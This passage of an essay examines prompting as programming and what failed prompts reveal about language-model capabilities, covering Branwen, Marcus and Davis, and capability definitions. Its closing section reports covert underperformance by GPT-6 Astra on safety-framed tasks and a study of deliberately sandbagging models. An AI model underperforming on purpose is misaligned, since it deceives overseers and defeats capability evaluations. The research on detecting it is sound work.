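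This is prompt programming in the strictest sense, but it has little to do with GPT-3. Nobody trained $\Gamma$ on text, its prompts are machine code, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic. The theorem doesn't imply that a trained model has a prompt for every task, let alone one in English.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) later found a prompt that makes a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, apply all 2,027 rules of a system that can imitate any computer. To apply each rule, the model only has to read a short piece of text and add the right symbols at the end. Repeating this step is enough for general computation, provided it can continue for long enough and the text has room to grow.

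Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, got the same result for Meta's Llama 4 with 1,857 rules, and then for networks with random weights that had not been trained on any text. For the random networks, they had to train a separate code to translate the rules' symbols into suitable inputs and back. If an untrained network is universal in this sense, universality can't be what makes a language model useful. Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that training improves "programmability", meaning how easy it is to find a prompt that works.

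Finding a prompt that works can be very hard. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a fixed transformer and a set of questions with their answers, deciding whether any prompt within a given length works well enough is NP-complete, even for a single question. No known algorithm solves every problem of that kind in a reasonable time. They also proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers. This is plausible because a long enough list of questions has more possible sets of answers than there are short prompts. It doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' theorem, which allows prompts of any length and any amount of working before the answer. These results concern worst cases, so they don't stop DSPy from finding good prompts in practice.

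### Software 3.0

The idea of prompting as programming reached its largest audience through Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran computer vision at Tesla. In a 2025 talk he described language models as a third kind of software. Latent Space, a newsletter that reconstructed the talk from listeners' tweets, titled that part "Prompts are now Programs". He returned to the idea in a 2026 interview, which *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes at length. In Software 1.0, people write code. In Software 2.0, they collect data and train a network, whose weights are the program. In Software 3.0, they write prompts, and the model acts as an interpreter, a program that carries out other programs as it reads them.

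Branwen drew much the same three-way contrast in 2020, though that alone doesn't show that Karpathy got it from the essay. Karpathy's written version also needs some care, because he explains in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) that a language model wrote it from a transcript of the interview and his earlier posts.

His best example is installing software. Developers used to publish a script for this, which had to anticipate every kind of computer. Now they can publish a paragraph for users to paste into an AI agent, which inspects the machine and works out the steps. Prompts in 2020 got text out of a model, but this one gets an agent to do work on a computer, running code that the user may never see.

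Karpathy's interpreter still lacks the guarantees of an ordinary one. He described an agent that was building an app for him and matched people's payments to their accounts by email address, which failed when someone used two different addresses.

### How much the wording still matters

The translation test showed how much format mattered to GPT-3, but the evidence from image models is more mixed. Liu and Chilton combined 12 subjects with 12 styles and tried nine phrasings of each combination, such as "an abstract painting of love" and "love in the style of abstract art". They found that phrasing made no significant difference but that the random seed, which sets the starting point of each image, did. They advised users to concentrate on keywords. However, their two judges agreed hardly more than chance would predict, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

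Knowing the right keywords takes practice. Reynolds and McDonell had hoped that anyone fluent in a language could now be a programmer. Oppenlaender and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2022 with 227 online workers. The participants could tell good prompts from bad ones and described pictures vividly, but almost none used the style terms that experienced users rely on. When 50 of them revised their prompts after seeing the results, the images did not get significantly better.

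Models trained to follow instructions need less careful prompting than GPT-3 did, but the text of the prompt still affects their results. *GEPA* (2025) presents a system in which a language model reads records of failed and successful attempts, writes down what went wrong, and revises the prompt. It beat the previous best prompt optimizer by 12% in accuracy on AIME 2025, a hard maths contest. Both systems had already tuned their prompts, so even the choice between two carefully prepared prompts made a sizeable difference. Llama 4 is also trained to follow instructions, but Lewandowski and colleagues needed an automated search, with feedback on the rules the model got wrong, to find a prompt that made it follow all 1,857 rules.

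These gains probably come more from the prompts' content than from lucky wording. GEPA's revisions add general rules learned from mistakes, which would also help a person new to the task. Karpathy thinks tone hardly matters any more, and said in 2026 that yelling at a model makes it work neither better nor worse.

A change of name in 2025 reflects this shift. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, welcomed "context engineering" as a better term than "prompt engineering". He quoted Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, who described the skill as supplying everything a model needs for a task to be "plausibly solvable". Karpathy agreed, because people associate "prompt" with a short request, while a serious application fills the context window with instructions, examples and retrieved documents.

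All of that is still text someone chose to give a model, so it is a prompt in Branwen's sense. But the advice is different. Branwen often fixed a bad result by disguising the request as the opening of a poetry anthology or a parent's question. That would not have helped the agent that matched accounts by email address, because its prompt needed to include the fact that a person can have more than one address.

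## What a failed prompt shows about a model's capabilities

If new wording can nearly double GPT-3's score on a translation test, a low score may be due to the wording. Branwen wrote in one of the essay's headings that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". The heading echoes computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Branwen wrote that when people published GPT-3 failures, he had often found that they were at fault, and that the real question was "whether any prompt works".

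Write $S(p)$ for "the model does the task reliably when given prompt $p$". On Branwen's view, a model can do a task if

$$\exists p\; S(p),$$

that is, if at least one such prompt exists. A single working prompt proves this. To disprove it, someone would have to show that every possible prompt fails, and GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens has room for about $10^{9628}$ different prompts. Fifty failures leave the question open as a matter of logic, though fifty varied and sensible failures do make a working prompt less likely.

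However, one good output doesn't show that a prompt works. Harding and Sharadin, two philosophers who have analysed what it means for a model to have a capability, imagine a program that picks every token at random. With luck it could produce any text, but nobody would credit it with any ability. Branwen compared prompting to an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident and easy to fail on purpose. A success is stronger evidence of a capability when the task is harder to get right by accident, so a good parody of Hemingway counts for much more than a correct "yes".

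Branwen also compared prompting to teaching a trick to a superintelligent cat. Sometimes the cat does it perfectly and sometimes it rolls over to lick itself, so its owner knows that "the problem is not that it can't but that it won't". That conclusion holds only if the owner has already seen the cat do the trick; otherwise, the comparison assumes the ability in dispute. "Won't" is also imprecise for a text predictor, because a silly answer is a good prediction when the prompt reads like the start of a joke.

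### The failures that critics collected

The best-known early failures are the six in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. In one prompt, somebody with a cold absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw.

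OpenAI hadn't given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3. They first tried their prompts in the game AI Dungeon and threw out the ones it handled well. A colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the rest on GPT-3 itself. Marcus and Davis published all 157 runs in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), grading 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

Branwen must have added this case to the essay after its first publication. It served as a warning about AI Dungeon, because GPT-3 had solved half of the prompts that failed in the game. The game did add its own processing, and it answered the first turn of a custom prompt with GPT-2. But the result doesn't show whether GPT-3 has common sense. Marcus and Davis, who called their own totals "essentially meaningless", wrote the prompts to be difficult and kept only the ones that had already failed once.

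The individual runs are more informative. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7, and for two of the six printed failures, the other run succeeded. In the other run of the table prompt, GPT-3 answered that the table should be taken apart. In the other run of the prompt about someone stirring a glass of lemonade with a cigarette, it described the butt getting stuck in the glass, but the article printed the run in which somebody goes on to found the Cremation Association of North America.

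Some of the successes are just as doubtful. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital after drinking bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis graded all three answers as correct. But it also wrote that the drinker died after drinking grape juice. In this format it apparently predicted a bad outcome whatever the person drank, so the three correct answers are poor evidence that it could tell poisons from safe drinks.

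Marcus and Davis expected the reply that a better prompt would work, and they supplied one themselves. In it, they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and offered two answers. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They objected in MIT Technology Review that a user has "no way of knowing in advance" which formulations will succeed. They thought GPT-3 had learned how words relate to other words and inferred nothing about the world, so an occasional right answer didn't show understanding. They therefore disagreed with Branwen about what a working prompt shows, not about whether one exists. This prompt is weak evidence for either side, because a guess between two answers is right half the time.

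Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti also published a critical test of GPT-3 in 2020. They gave it the equation x + 40000 = 100000, and it answered 50000 instead of 60000. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to their paper, quotes this answer. The numbers had no commas. Since commas helped GPT-3 so much with sums, the format may have caused this failure, rather than an inability to do algebra.

Branwen had written that a prompt could tell GPT-3 not to answer nonsense questions, and a user of the forum LessWrong had prompted it to reply "yo be real" to them. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. To test this, he added "I don't know" as a third possible reply and put three worked examples in the prompt. He published every question he asked with it. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, though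 the question is meaningful. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Of the seven questions it answered, it got five right. Davis judged this better than chance but "certainly not reliable".

Also in 2022, Scott Alexander reran the six failures from the article on a newer GPT-3 and got four right answers, one questionable and one wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran 80 of their prompts and found a 50% success rate, up from 45% in 2020. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could not have detected any decline. Some answers did get worse. For example, the old version had correctly worked out that seven frogs were left on a log, but the new one answered five. The same problem weakens Branwen's use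 of the AI Dungeon cases, because when outputs vary at random, rerunning only the failures will turn up some successes.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that models had become more likely to get any given example right. But he thought they had improved because they were trained on more text, possibly including the published examples, and that they still lacked a model of the world. If getting a previously failed example right never counts as evidence of understanding, his position is as hard to refute as Branwen's. Marcus did offer a test, though, as he was willing to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4.

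### A doubt about both sides

The blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) agreed with Branwen in *larger language models may disappoint you* that prompting badly underestimates what a model can do in principle. People write many foolish things, so a good predictor of human text has to reproduce mistakes as well as knowledge.

But nostalgebraist thought the enthusiasts were overlooking ways that prompting can overstate a model's abilities. A larger model is better at guessing which task a prompt is asking for, and readers easily mistake this for being better at the task. Also, when a person keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, the result measures the person and the model together. The person's knowledge of language goes into every revision, so nobody can say how well the model would have done alone.

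As an alternative to prompting, nost suggested training the model on the task, which would signal directly what the tester wants, as food at the end of a maze does for a mouse. GPT-3's few-shot scores were mostly about as good as those of a finetuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts had shown, or the extra size had added very little, and nost thought that no amount of prompting could settle which was true. A note from November 2021 retracted the claim that no one knew the answer. By then, P-tuning, a method that trains the prompt itself, had brought GPT models level with BERT models of similar size on a standard set of language tests.

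### When a working prompt proves too little

Taken alone, Branwen's rule makes every claim of ability impossible to refute, because its defender can always say that the right prompt hasn't been found yet. In practice, Branwen was willing to consider that the model might be incapable once he had ruled out his four usual causes of error. However, nobody can completely rule out a bad prompt. A claim of ability becomes testable only when the person making it produces the prompt, or says in advance how long an unsuccessful search would have to last before they dropped the claim.

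A prompt can also supply the answer. Harding and Sharadin give the example "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model replies 57, which is correct, without adding the numbers. Real cases are less obvious. In the 2020 dialogues that led GPT-3 through maths problems, a person decided each step, which was arguably the hardest part.

The third risk is luck, and here the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a test has 20 true-or-false questions and a prompt makes the model guess. The probability of 16 or more right answers is

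$$\frac{\binom{20}{16}+\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}}=\frac{6196}{1048576}\approx 0.0059.$$

If 1,000 such prompts produce independent guesses, about six will score 16 or more, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Someone who tries them all and publishes the best can therefore report at least 80% accuracy for a model that is only guessing. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh questions guards against this, because a lucky prompt again has only a 0.6% chance of scoring 16 or more. Different prompts on one model tend to produce similar answers, so a real search contains fewer independent guesses than this example. But programs such as DSPy have made it easy to try very many prompts.

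### The absence that Branwen accepted

Branwen made one exception to his own rule when he claimed that no prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently. He based the claim on tokenization, which hides the sounds of words because two words that sound alike may have no token in common.

Branwen could also check predictions that followed from the mechanism. GPT-3 should do better on tasks that depend on letters when the prompt exposes the letters, and it did on anagrams and acrostics. Other API users tried hard to make GPT-3 rhyme, partly to prove him wrong, and got only common rhymes that it could have memorized. The mechanism and these results together are much better grounds for saying that GPT-3 can't do something than many failed prompts alone, because they explain why the next prompt should fail too.

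Branwen's evidence that tokenization kept GPT-3 from rhyming doesn't amount to proof. He acknowledged that a model could learn by brute force which tokens sound alike, and his attempts to spell out the sounds for GPT-3 brought no breakthrough, so he never saw it rhyme with the supposed obstacle removed. He also wrongly expected larger models to improve only slightly. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also reads tokens, often picks the rhyming word before it starts a line of a couplet. Tokenization made rhyme hard to learn, and there may well have been no prompt that would get GPT-3 to rhyme, but a later model learned to do it despite tokenization.

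### What counts as having a capability

An appendix to OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a GPT model trained further on computer code, contains a definition close to Branwen's rule. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform it. Getting the model to perform the task through prompt engineering is enough to show this, as is finetuning it on far less data than its original training used. The researchers needed the definition to distinguish what a model can't do from what it can do but doesn't. For example, Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, even though it could write better code.

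Harding and Sharadin add a condition meant to exclude coincidences: a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. "Trying" here means only that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output, which an evaluator can test by changing the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The prompt that dictates 57 fails the first check. GPT-3's treatment of the cranberry juice also fails it, because replacing bleach with grape juice still led to disaster.

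Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) are stricter about what counts as failure. They average a model's performance over many questions and prompts, and count a capability as present if the average stays well above a baseline and small changes in wording don't destroy it. They call a capability "latent" if prompting or an intervention on the model's activations can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need more training.

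*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability on each problem by the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The model counts as incapable below about 0.023, capable at 0.125 or above, and in transition in between. The lower limit comes from a statistical rule of thumb, which puts the true success rate below about 3/128, with 95% confidence, when all 128 attempts fail. The upper limit is one expected success in eight attempts.

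Wang and colleagues hold that a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling lacks the capability, an inference Branwen rejected. In their own example, a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.0024. It would then fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, even though it has some skill at every step. Raising each step to 70% gives 0.168, above the upper limit. Wang and colleagues regard this as a new capability, while Branwen would presumably say that the model already had part of it.

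To compare the definitions, suppose researchers test a model on four-option multiple-choice questions using 100 prompts. Two prompts give 90% accuracy, even on new questions, and the other 98 give 25%, the rate for guessing. The average across all 100 prompts is 26.3%.

| Definition | Can the model do the task? |
|---|---|
| Some prompt works (Branwen, Codex paper) | Yes |
| It reliably succeeds when it tries (Harding and Sharadin) | Yes, if the answers under the two good prompts change with the question and survive rewording |
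| High average over prompts | No, but the ability is latent |
| At least 0.125 per problem | The threshold can't tell, because blind guessing already reaches 0.25 |

Wang and colleagues' experiments used algebra problems with no options to guess from, so the last result isn't a fault in them. It does mean that the threshold is unsuitable for multiple-choice tests. The average also has a weakness, because it depends on which prompts the researchers include. If they had tried only paraphrases of the two good prompts, the average might have been close to 90%.

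In this example, "some prompt works" seems to me the right summary for a security team but the wrong one for an ordinary user. Someone who writes one prompt without knowing about the good ones should expect 26.3%, which is the unreliability Marcus and Davis complained about. Someone who can search for a good prompt, or copy one from a forum, gets 90%.

### Reporting that a model can't do something

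Safety evaluators have to plan for people who keep searching for a prompt that works. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities, tests are meant to approximate everything an adversary could extract. Testers are supposed to use the strongest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available software around it. In 2025, OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, described such results as a lower bound because better prompting, finetuning or longer runs might bring out more.

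That is an institutional version of Branwen's rule. It means evaluators should report a negative result as "it failed 128 times with this prompt, these tools and this much finetuning", which is more informative than "the model cannot do this". Even then, the statistical limit of 2.3% applies only to the setup they used.

Elicitation is harder if the model holds back. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when the tasks were framed as capabilities research. Better prompts may not close such a gap. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden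 performance, but training on a single correct demonstration did. Because this training sometimes also improved models that had not been holding back, a higher score was not enough to identify the models that had.
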